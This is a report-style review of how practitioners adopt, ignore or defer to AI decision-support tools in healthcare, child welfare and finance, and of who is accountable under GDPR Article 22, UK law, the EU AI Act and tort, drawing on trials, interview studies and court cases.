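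In the arbiter arrangement, a banker said that customers whom the system had refused asked her why, and she had to explain a decision she hadn't made and help them work out what to do next. In the manager arrangement, a person may formally have the last word. A recruiting director could reject the AI's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". In the terms used earlier, that tool directs decisions even though it only recommends.

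Lee and colleagues call the mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning workers answer for outcomes they no longer control. Their evidence for three distinct arrangements is limited. All six healthcare workers described assistants, all five finance workers described arbiters, and all five people in management settings described managers, so the differences could come partly from the type of work. The distinction is still useful for planning because it prompts a team to check both the accountability and the authority of each person.

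Sepsis Watch shows why the check has to cover everyone. The tool was an assistant to the physician, who made the decision and answered for it, but it was closer to a manager for the nurse, who had to make a phone call for every red or black card whether or not she thought it worthwhile. When a physician asked the nurse to justify a risk score, she was also in much the same position as the banker. Letting nurses skip needless calls gave them some authority over work they already answered for.

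Lee and colleagues recommend asking before deployment where the AI will fit into the decision, who will be accountable for its output, and what that person will need as a result. At Duke, asking these questions might have shown that nurses needed something to say when physicians asked about a score.

### Bringing practitioners in early

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI on the Front Lines* describes a study of decision-support tools that found frequent conflicts between project sponsors' needs and end users' priorities. When developers addressed users' concerns about workflow and autonomy, the two sides could reconcile their interests, and users adopted the tools more readily. Duke had a similar conflict between hospital leaders, who wanted more patients to receive the full treatment on time, and emergency physicians, who wanted fewer interruptions. Dropping the needless calls helped the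 physicians without giving up the leaders' goal.

Watching how people work can reveal problems that wouldn't come up in a meeting. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) describes the design of a tool for decisions about implanting mechanical heart pumps. Earlier fieldwork had found that senior physicians made these decisions on ward rounds, in hallways and in meetings, while other staff used the computers, so a tool that had to be opened on a computer would have reached the wrong people. The researchers put a small survival forecast in the corner of the slides for a meeting that the physicians already attended. Clinicians' responses suggested that they would be more likely to notice and accept it there. But the hospitals wouldn't allow forecasts for patients awaiting a decision, so the researchers couldn't test whether it changed anyone's mind.

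Some roles go unfilled because each group assumes that somebody else has them. *It is there, and you need it, so why do you not* (Simkute, Luger and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five AI developers and five scientists at a research centre. One developer assumed that each group of scientists had a technically skilled member who would install the software. But the scientists were struggling to install it, and one had large amounts of data she could not analyse. Simkute and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on rules for working together.

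Participatory design goes further than consultation by giving the people affected a part in the decisions. Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* that participants know details developers lack, and that people who will live with a system should have a say in it. They would begin by discussing whether the problem needs AI at all. The Situate AI Guidebook, which researchers developed with US public agencies and community advocates, provides questions for this stage about a proposed system's goals, its social and legal effects, the limits of the data, and how the agency would govern it.

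The evidence that these methods work consists of case studies, interviews and argument. None of the works described here compares projects that involved practitioners early with similar projects that did not. Well-run organisations may be more likely to consult their staff and also more likely to succeed for other reasons. Participatory projects can also leave people out. Duke's project included many clinicians but did not directly involve patients, and the team relied on an ethics review and existing clinical care to protect patients' interests.

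There is still a good case for involving practitioners early, because some mistakes take a lot of work to fix later. A team may need only a week to change who receives an alert, but to change the predicted outcome it has to prepare the data, train the model and test it again.

### A role agreement for a hospital alert

A team can put its choices on one page and have each group sign it before development starts. The example below is for an imaginary hospital planning a sepsis alert like Duke's. It adds discretion over calls and a route for disagreement, both of which Duke's nurses initially lacked.

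| Step | Who acts | What the model may do | What staff record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the alert | Response nurse, within 15 minutes | Add a patient to the nurse's list, but not page a physician | A short reason for calling or not calling |
| 2. Decide on treatment | Emergency physician | Nothing; it may not order tests or drugs | "Treat", "don't treat" or "check again in an hour", with a short reason for each |
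| 3. Handle disagreement | Nurse may ask a second physician to look; the treating physician still decides | Nothing | Both opinions and the final decision |
| 4. Follow up | Bedside nurse gives treatment; response nurse tracks it | List overdue steps | The time of each step |
| 5. Watch performance | A named physician and a data analyst, every two weeks | Supply its log of alerts | Correct alerts, missed cases, overrides and nurses' time |
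| 6. Review the roles | A committee of nurses, physicians, managers and a patient representative | Nothing; the committee can switch it off | What changed and why |

Suppose the model adds a patient with a cough to the list at 3 a.m. The nurse reads the chart, sees a rising lactate level and calls the physician, who thinks the patient's chronic lung disease explains the symptoms and chooses "don't treat". This is an override, and the physician records the reason as "flare-up of lung disease". The nurse is still worried, so she asks a second physician, who suggests repeating the test. The treating physician changes the entry to "check again in an hour". Everyone has acted within their role, and the record will later help the hospital learn who was right.

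Physicians give a reason whether or not they treat, so overriding the AI takes no extra paperwork. Entering a reason should take only a few seconds, or staff will start choosing the first one on the list.

The agreement also needs to say what triggers a review. This hospital might choose the following:

- Fewer than 10 of the last 100 high-risk alerts were correct.
- A patient with sepsis received treatment late after the model gave no alert.
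- Nurses spend more than an hour per shift on checks and calls.
- Somebody plans to change the model, its threshold or the people who receive its alerts.
- A member of staff reports a concern about how colleagues are using it.

The last trigger resembles one at Duke, where a one-page fact sheet on the model lists concerns from clinical staff as a reason to stop using it. The first trigger is based on Duke's figures. If one in five high-risk alerts is correct, the hospital should expect about 20 correct alerts in every 100. It would see fewer than 10 correct alerts by chance in only about one of every 400 sets of 100. At seven high-risk patients a day, 100 alerts would take about two weeks.

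A high override rate isn't on the list, because physicians should reject most alerts when only one in five is correct. The count of correct alerts can also be too low, because prompt treatment may keep a patient from ever meeting the sepsis criteria, making a useful alert look false. Physicians should therefore read a sample of the charts before the committee changes anyone's role.

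## Why do practitioners adopt, ignore or abandon these tools?

Practitioners may not use a tool even when its role has been carefully planned, and a tool they open every day may have little influence on what they decide. When people claim that staff have "accepted" a tool, they often mix up four things.

| | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use | A doctor agrees to try the tool | Ask her, or count who signs up |
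| Stated trust | She says that its output is reliable | Give her a questionnaire |
| Actual reliance | She decides differently because of the output | Compare decisions with and without it |
| Deserved reliance | She follows the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong | Compare her decisions with the right answers |

The first three don't guarantee the fourth, or even each other. For example, the doctors in Biro's simulation mostly trusted the drafted replies but missed serious errors in them.

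### The TRICORDER trial of AI stethoscopes

General practitioners (GPs) already listen to patients' hearts, so a stethoscope with built-in AI should suit the way they work. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a trial of 205 UK general practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. The trial randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no predictions for a weakly pumping heart (a common form of heart failure), an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and heart valve disease.

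After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no increase. The stethoscopes also did not shift diagnoses from hospital admissions to the community, where doctors might have caught the disease earlier. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that detection of the other two conditions did not increase significantly either.

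Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that patients whom clinicians examined with the device were twice as likely as comparison patients to be diagnosed with heart failure, three and a half times as likely with atrial fibrillation, and almost twice as likely with valve disease. But diagnoses did not increase overall, which Medcalf, in Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, attributes mainly to inconsistent use.

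The trial can't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The researchers randomised practices, but the trial's protocol, which Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, let clinicians choose which patients to examine. A doctor is more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is breathless or has swollen ankles, and such a patient is more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the doctor uses. The researchers compared examined patients with similar ones, but two patients with identical records can differ in ways that only their doctor notices. Clinicians who kept using the device may also have been keener to look for heart disease. The higher detection is therefore an association, and some of it would probably have appeared with an ordinary stethoscope.

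The overall result limits how many cases the device can have added. Medcalf reports 1,342 new heart failure cases in the practices that had it. If the true rate ratio were 1.02, the top of the confidence interval, the device would account for only about 26 of them. If the device really doubled detection among examined patients, it would account for half of the cases in that group, so the group could have contained only about 52 cases. If it contained many more, much of the apparent doubling came from which patients clinicians chose to examine. This calculation is rough, but it is a reason not to treat the doubled figure as the gain every practice would get from using the device more.

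More use would also have meant more false alarms. Digital Health reports that a blood test or scan showed that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. The researchers advise using it only for patients with symptoms.

### Why did practices stop using the stethoscopes?

The device's 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. By the end of the year, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health. Pillay's commentary on the trial, *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, puts the share that had stopped altogether at nearly 40 percent. Five practices made 34 percent of all the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth. The protocol treated fewer than five recordings per practice per month as a reason to intervene, but the average over 12 months was about 11, which would have hidden how unevenly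 practices used the device.

Kelshiker, quoted by Medcalf, says use of the device fell in some practices because it added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic health records. Pillay adds that clinicians had to enter results by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clean recording. When the researchers asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked a connection to the records above payment. Unwillingness to try the device can't explain much of the decline, because these practices had volunteered for the trial.

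A 15-second recording can therefore add much more than 15 seconds to an appointment. The protocol required the clinician to install an app on her own phone and pair it with the stethoscope. She then had to record a clear signal, read the result and, without a connection to the records, type it in. If this adds two minutes, a GP who uses the device for ten of 30 daily patients would lose 20 minutes a day, and most of those ten patients would get a negative result.

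Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, an American trial in which an algorithm analysed heart tracings that clinicians had already ordered. An alert in the patient's record then recommended a scan. Nearly all the clinicians used the tool, and detection rose. The comparison supports the clinicians' account, but the two trials also differed in their patients, tests and health systems. Nobody has yet shown that GPs would keep using the same stethoscope if it were connected to their records.

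A practice might also have had good reason to stop, for example if clinicians saw so many false alarms and so few useful discoveries that the device wasn't worth the time. In a separate study that Hinze describes, an AI stethoscope detected 12 of 13 cases of valve disease, compared with 6 of 13 for an ordinary one, but it also raised more false alarms. Trained study staff operated the AI stethoscope, so the result is better evidence of how well the device detects disease than of its value in a ten-minute appointment.

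### Social workers and a score they could disregard

Social workers in Douglas County, Colorado, were told to open and consider a risk score, but they did not have to follow it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings, which covered 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The tool resembled the one in Grimon and Mills's trial, with scores that ranged from 1 to 20 and were not based on the new allegation. The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores, and those teams looked at them after an initial discussion.

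Workers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. When such a score matched their decision, they noted the agreement and moved on. Middling scores frustrated them because they still had to decide whether to investigate. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12. The screen also showed the share of children at each score who would probably enter foster care, which could have helped workers interpret the 12. But they discussed only the score, and Eiermann and colleagues found no sign that they had agreed on a level of risk that would justify a visit.

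When a score conflicted with their view, workers usually explained why the tool was wrong. They gave three main reasons:

- It relied too much on the past. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns.
- It gave certain facts too much weight. Workers suspected that a parent's drinking raised the score even when it posed no current threat to the child.
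- It lacked context. Workers knew, for example, that some families were already seeing a social worker, or that a parent named in old allegations no longer had the child overnight.

Some of these explanations were sound, since the model did lack the new allegation, but others were guesses. For example, workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this model did not use them. Eiermann and colleagues also never saw workers question a score that agreed with their own judgment, even though those scores lacked the same information. A team that has made a mistake can therefore be reassured by a score that matches its judgment and dismiss one that doesn't.

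The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged colleagues to take the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, the child already had an open case, so the team had set aside a new allegation of sexual abuse. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions.

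The workers opened the tool as instructed and sometimes made a game of guessing the score. They did not openly resist it or treat it as a threat to their authority, but they did not rely on it much. An agency that measured adoption by how often workers opened the tool would have missed this.

The recordings come from one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the workers knew researchers would study them. The workers had three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. A transcript also can't show when a worker silently reconsiders. Two changed decisions don't prove that a score is useless either, because in Grimon and Mills's trial children came to less harm even though teams investigated no more families.

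### Agreement without trust in Allegheny County

Workers in Allegheny County had similar doubts about their tool's score but more reason to follow it, because the county had made investigation the default at high scores. About five years after the tool's launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022).

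Several workers felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but workers sensed that they had exceeded one in some months. Some said they therefore occasionally agreed with a high score against their own judgement. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

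A supervisor who gave in to this pressure could face complaints from the caseworker who had to visit the family. The supervisor couldn't easily explain the decision, because caseworkers did not see the score.

Overriding the default also took more work, since staff had to write down their reasons. The tool's designers wanted this step to encourage reflection and collect feedback on mistaken scores. Workers found it tedious and often received no reply, and the replies they did receive tended to defend the score. "We are told why we're wrong," one participant said. Some stopped sending feedback, and workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, which would look like growing trust in the county's records.

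The county had told workers little about the model because its designers worried that staff might alter the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers investigated for themselves by betting on scores before seeing them, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They correctly learned some things, such as that repeated reports raise the score. But they also thought that larger families always scored higher, when the model slightly lowered the score for each additional child. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information, and a call worker compared using the tool to religious faith.

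These interviews help explain an earlier finding that workers in the same county had disregarded many mistaken scores. Kawakami and colleagues watched workers use facts the model didn't have. In one case, workers overrode a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's records, because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative.

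Comparing the two counties suggests that workers' trust in the score is a poor guide to whether they follow it. Workers in both places doubted the score and thought it lacked context. In Douglas County they mostly kept their own decisions, while in Allegheny County some followed the score because disagreeing seemed risky. The Allegheny evidence comes from thirteen people at one office, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision, and those people may have misjudged what managers wanted.

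### Does control bring buy-in?

If pressure produces reluctant agreement, giving practitioners more control might win their support. The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect but generally better algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and their accuracy improved as a result.

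The size of the adjustment the researchers allowed made little difference. People seemed to want some control rather than a lot of it. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the algorithm was better than they were.

Later replications mostly support the main result. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process*, again found that people accepted an algorithm more readily when they could change its output. Letting them influence its input had only a limited effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) mostly confirmed that control over the output reduces people's aversion to algorithms, but noted problems with reproducibility. In their experiments, choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use it, but choosing its inputs did not.

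The finding about inputs matters for Allegheny County, where one call worker wanted to "remove some things out of the score" and see what happened. The experiments suggest that being able to do this might not make workers much more willing to use the tool, but it could still help them understand it. Several workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they could better judge when to trust a score if they knew what had produced it.

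Forecasting for a small payment is very different from deciding whether a child is safe, but clinicians also say control matters to them. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 GPs, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians in England about a planned tool for patients with several long-term illnesses. The researchers asked most of them to imagine choosing an antidepressant for "Janet", whose other medicines might interact with it. The interviewees expected AI to make such decisions safer, but only if an experienced clinician could see the reasons for a recommendation and make the final decision. They also wanted the tool to work with existing systems and save time, practical conditions that were missing in TRICORDER.

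In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026), 22 health workers expressed similar views. They supported AI as an addition to their own judgement, and their trust depended on local testing, the institution's endorsement and clear rules about responsibility.

Both studies measure what people say they would accept. Eighteen of Cooper's 20 interviewees had little or no experience of AI in health care, so they were mostly predicting their own behaviour. In TRICORDER, which is a useful check on such predictions, clinicians decided when to use the stethoscope and what to do about the result, but most practices still gave it up or rarely used it. Many practitioners may need this control, but it doesn't make up for a tool that slows them down.

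Practitioners who have formal control over a decision can also have little control in practice. Allegheny County's supervisors had the authority to reject any score, but some hesitated to use it. To find out whether staff have real control, a manager could ask what happened to the last person who overrode the tool several times in a week.

Involving staff in the design may also help, as it perhaps did with the nurses who used Sepsis Watch. But like the experiments on control, this is evidence about acceptance, which doesn't show that a tool is good. In Dietvorst's experiments, people thought more highly of an algorithm when they could adjust it, although the algorithm was the same. Their higher opinion was useful because the algorithm forecast better than they did. Letting people make small adjustments could just as easily win support for a tool that makes decisions worse.

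### What do patients trust?

Patients rarely see the software, but they may hear that their doctor used it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI gave descriptive support, such as highlighting features in a retinal image. In others it gave diagnostic support and also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

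In the first experiment, 489 people rated their trust in the decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 with no AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Only the drop for diagnostic support was statistically significant. People also thought a doctor who used diagnostic support was less trustworthy and less likely to consider their individual circumstances.

The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output.

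| What the doctor did | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Saw descriptive support at once | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Judged first, then saw descriptive support | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Saw a suggested diagnosis at once | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Judged first, then saw a suggested diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

People trusted the decisions least when the doctor saw the AI's suggested diagnosis immediately. When the doctor judged first, people trusted decisions made with diagnostic support about as much as those made with descriptive support. Participants' comments suggest that the order mattered because many worried a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and several wanted the AI as an independent second opinion. Some also valued hearing the doctor's own assessment before the AI's result.

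Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust, and in the first experiment it did not differ significantly between the groups. Every imagined visit ended with a worrying result that called for action, so people may have been inclined to follow the advice even if they were uneasy about how the doctor had reached it.

The participants were about 25 on average, and most were women. Most were also part-time students with jobs. Older people with glaucoma might answer differently, particularly about a doctor they have known for years. The differences were modest, with about half a point between the two ways of using a suggested diagnosis. The stories all left out whether the AI agreed with the doctor and whether it was right.

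A clinic could use these results to decide how to describe its AI to patients, but they are a weaker basis for choosing a workflow. Participants assumed that a doctor who judges first is better protected from the AI's mistakes. In Schlicker's experiment with heart sounds, answering first gave no measurable protection, and in Everett's trial the doctors who saw the model's analysis first did at least as well as those who judged first. Patients may therefore trust a procedure more even though it doesn't make their diagnosis more accurate.

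## Who is accountable when a practitioner decides with AI support?

Suppose software marks an X-ray as normal, an emergency doctor agrees, and the patient walks on a broken ankle for two weeks. A patient harmed this way may want an explanation, somebody to blame, or compensation. These are different kinds of accountability, and different parties may have to provide them.

| What accountability means | What the patient asks | Who might have to answer |
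|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | "Why did you send me home?" | The doctor, who may not know why the software marked the X-ray as normal |
| Taking the blame | "Whose mistake was it?" | The doctor, the manager who chose the software, or the company that built it |
| Paying for the harm | "Who will compensate me?" | Usually the hospital or an insurer |

The patient can't sue the software, because it isn't a legal person. An employer usually pays for an employee's negligence, even if a professional regulator disciplines the employee. The hospital may then try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. But the patient isn't a party to that contract, and the developer may have capped its liability. *Law Pod UK latest episode* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) describes a podcast in which lawyers discuss the difficulty of using contracts to address harm caused by AI.

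Practitioners may also have to explain decisions they did not make. The banker in Lee and colleagues' interviews had to explain loan refusals that software had decided. European data protection law addresses a version of this problem.

### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

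The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber broke this rule when its software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the fine also covered failures to inform drivers. Uber has appealed.

Decision support does not necessarily fall outside Article 22 just because a person makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but wouldn't disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added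 that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

The court applied three conditions:

1. There has to be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score did.
3. It has to affect the person significantly. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

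The score counted as a decision in itself because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The CJEU also worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't have the necessary information.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on the factual finding about banks' behaviour, so the same software could support decisions at one organisation and make them at another. The court set no percentage as the threshold, but "almost all" is a high bar. Allegheny County's default probably wouldn't meet it if EU law applied there, because staff overrode the default so often.

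Agreement rates can also mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 95 of them without seeing the scores, the scores made very little difference. If they would have refused only 60, the scores changed the outcome in more than a third of the cases. An organisation can measure this effect by comparing decisions made with and without the score, as the Colorado trial did, but the judgment doesn't require such a comparison.

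### The Austrian job-seeker case

An Austrian dispute shows how much a ruling can depend on what judges examine. The public employment service, AMS, developed a tool that uses personal data to assess job seekers' prospects. Advisers see the result and decide how to help each person. The data protection authority banned the tool in 2020, but a federal court lifted the ban, partly because the results did not bind advisers.

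The Supreme Administrative Court reversed that judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. According to IOE, an international employers' organisation, the court considered the algorithm decisive in the counselling process and thought the categories could limit people's opportunities. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) discuss the ruling together with SCHUFA. The ruling extended the idea to a setting where one public body both produced and used the score, whereas the credit case had involved a separate agency and lender.

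The federal court reviewed the case again and found the tool lawful on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* reports that the court confirmed the advisers' full authority over decisions, and PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that they could override the assessments.

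Authority to override is a weak sign of independence if advisers hesitate to use it, as some supervisors in Allegheny County did. Austria's supreme court has since restated the test in another case, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), as whether the profiling decisively guides what the third party does. That depends on how the third party behaves in practice, which a job description doesn't show.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement in the UK?

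The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, such as risk scoring.

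EU law prohibits solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The UK now generally allows them if the organisation follows Article 22C, which requires it to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health records, so a hospital has less freedom to automate than a shop.

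The Article 22C safeguards don't apply if human involvement is meaningful. That gives an organisation a reason to add a reviewer in name only, since the person would then lose her safeguards and get no real review in return. The data protection regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), tries to prevent this. It expects a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
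- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, before it affects the person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because some people would get no review. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a harder example from recruitment, in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The manager made a human decision about the successful candidate, but the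 rejection was in effect automated.

A different part of the Act requires less human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An official who approves everything without reading it would still have had that opportunity.

The ICO's criteria are much stricter, but they describe the conditions for a good review. A reviewer can meet all of them and still fail to notice a malfunction, as most of Schlicker's participants did. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) already reports inconsistent practice. The rules may also change, because ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

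### Does an official have to ask whether the AI works?

Even an official who is meaningfully involved in a decision may know too little about a tool to rely on it. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older British rule covers this situation.

The rule comes from a dispute about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective schools, which meant choosing pupils before the next school year. The education secretary doubted that it could choose them in time, especially as teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the House of Lords, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about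 the teachers' threat, but hadn't established whether the council could make a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq would apply the duty to the AI system as well as to the facts of the case. Suppose a council uses software to recommend which applicants need housing most urgently, and an officer checks that each applicant's age, income and address are correct. Under Huq's argument, the council should also know whether the software is suitable and reliable. Software that accurately predicts rent arrears could be reliable but unsuitable, because arrears are a poor guide to who needs a home. How much the council has to find out would depend on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the recommendation.

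Courts are reluctant to interfere with such inquiries. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, judges said that the public authority decides how far to investigate, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have considered its inquiries sufficient. Huq reports that Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts this standard is enough and would make the duty to inquire more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because, when an authority relies substantially on an AI tool's recommendation, information about the tool may be so central that deciding without it would be irrational.

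A court could adopt Huq's view without inventing a new test, but it leaves authorities a lot of leeway, since a short summary from the vendor might persuade a court that some inquiry took place. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* is more cautious, warning councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they were. Another concern is automation bias, which Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, connect with partly automated government decisions.

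Applying Tameside in this way would put the duty to inquire on the institution. A council can test a model once for all its officers, who can't each test it between appointments. A court that finds the inquiries inadequate can set the decision aside and have the council decide again, but it will seldom award compensation.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the design of the tool. Developers of high-risk systems have to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The category includes many systems that affect access to credit, public benefits and justice, and some medical devices. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

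- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these duties cover the developer, the employer and the practitioner, which is an improvement on only naming a responsible person. But being aware of automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it, and the articles don't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

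Organisations also have longer to prepare than the Act originally allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The GDPR and ordinary negligence law apply in the meantime.

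### Insurance denials in California

Some American laws reserve certain decisions for clinicians. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to review treatment requests. The software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and own clinician's recommendation.

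California's requirement that reviewers consider the patient's history matters because a licensed reviewer can be as passive as any other. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna disputed the account. A reviewer working at that speed could not meet California's requirement, because nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A regulator would still need the insurer's logs to find out how quickly its reviewers worked.

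### The moral crumple zone

All of these rules keep a human near the decision, which may expose them to blame for things they couldn't control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the design of the control room had helped cause them.

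A doctor who signs off on a model's output can be in a similar position. She may have two minutes for the case, no information about how often the model fails, and a manager who expects her to keep up. If she misses an error, her signature is the easiest thing for an investigator to find.

Some practitioners are less exposed. The Colorado teams had their own information and were free to ignore the score, so it would be reasonable to hold them responsible for a careless decision. Removing blame altogether could also make people less careful. A fair inquiry would examine what the practitioner, the managers and the developers could each realistically have noticed and changed.

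### How do mock jurors judge doctors who use AI?

Experiments with the public give some idea of where blame might fall. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four versions of the story, in which the AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

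When the AI recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors in the same way. Following AI therefore seemed less risky for doctors than many lawyers had feared. A doctor who knew these results might follow a recommendation to protect herself, much as Kentucky's judges may have done when a recommendation reduced the consequences they faced for a mistake.

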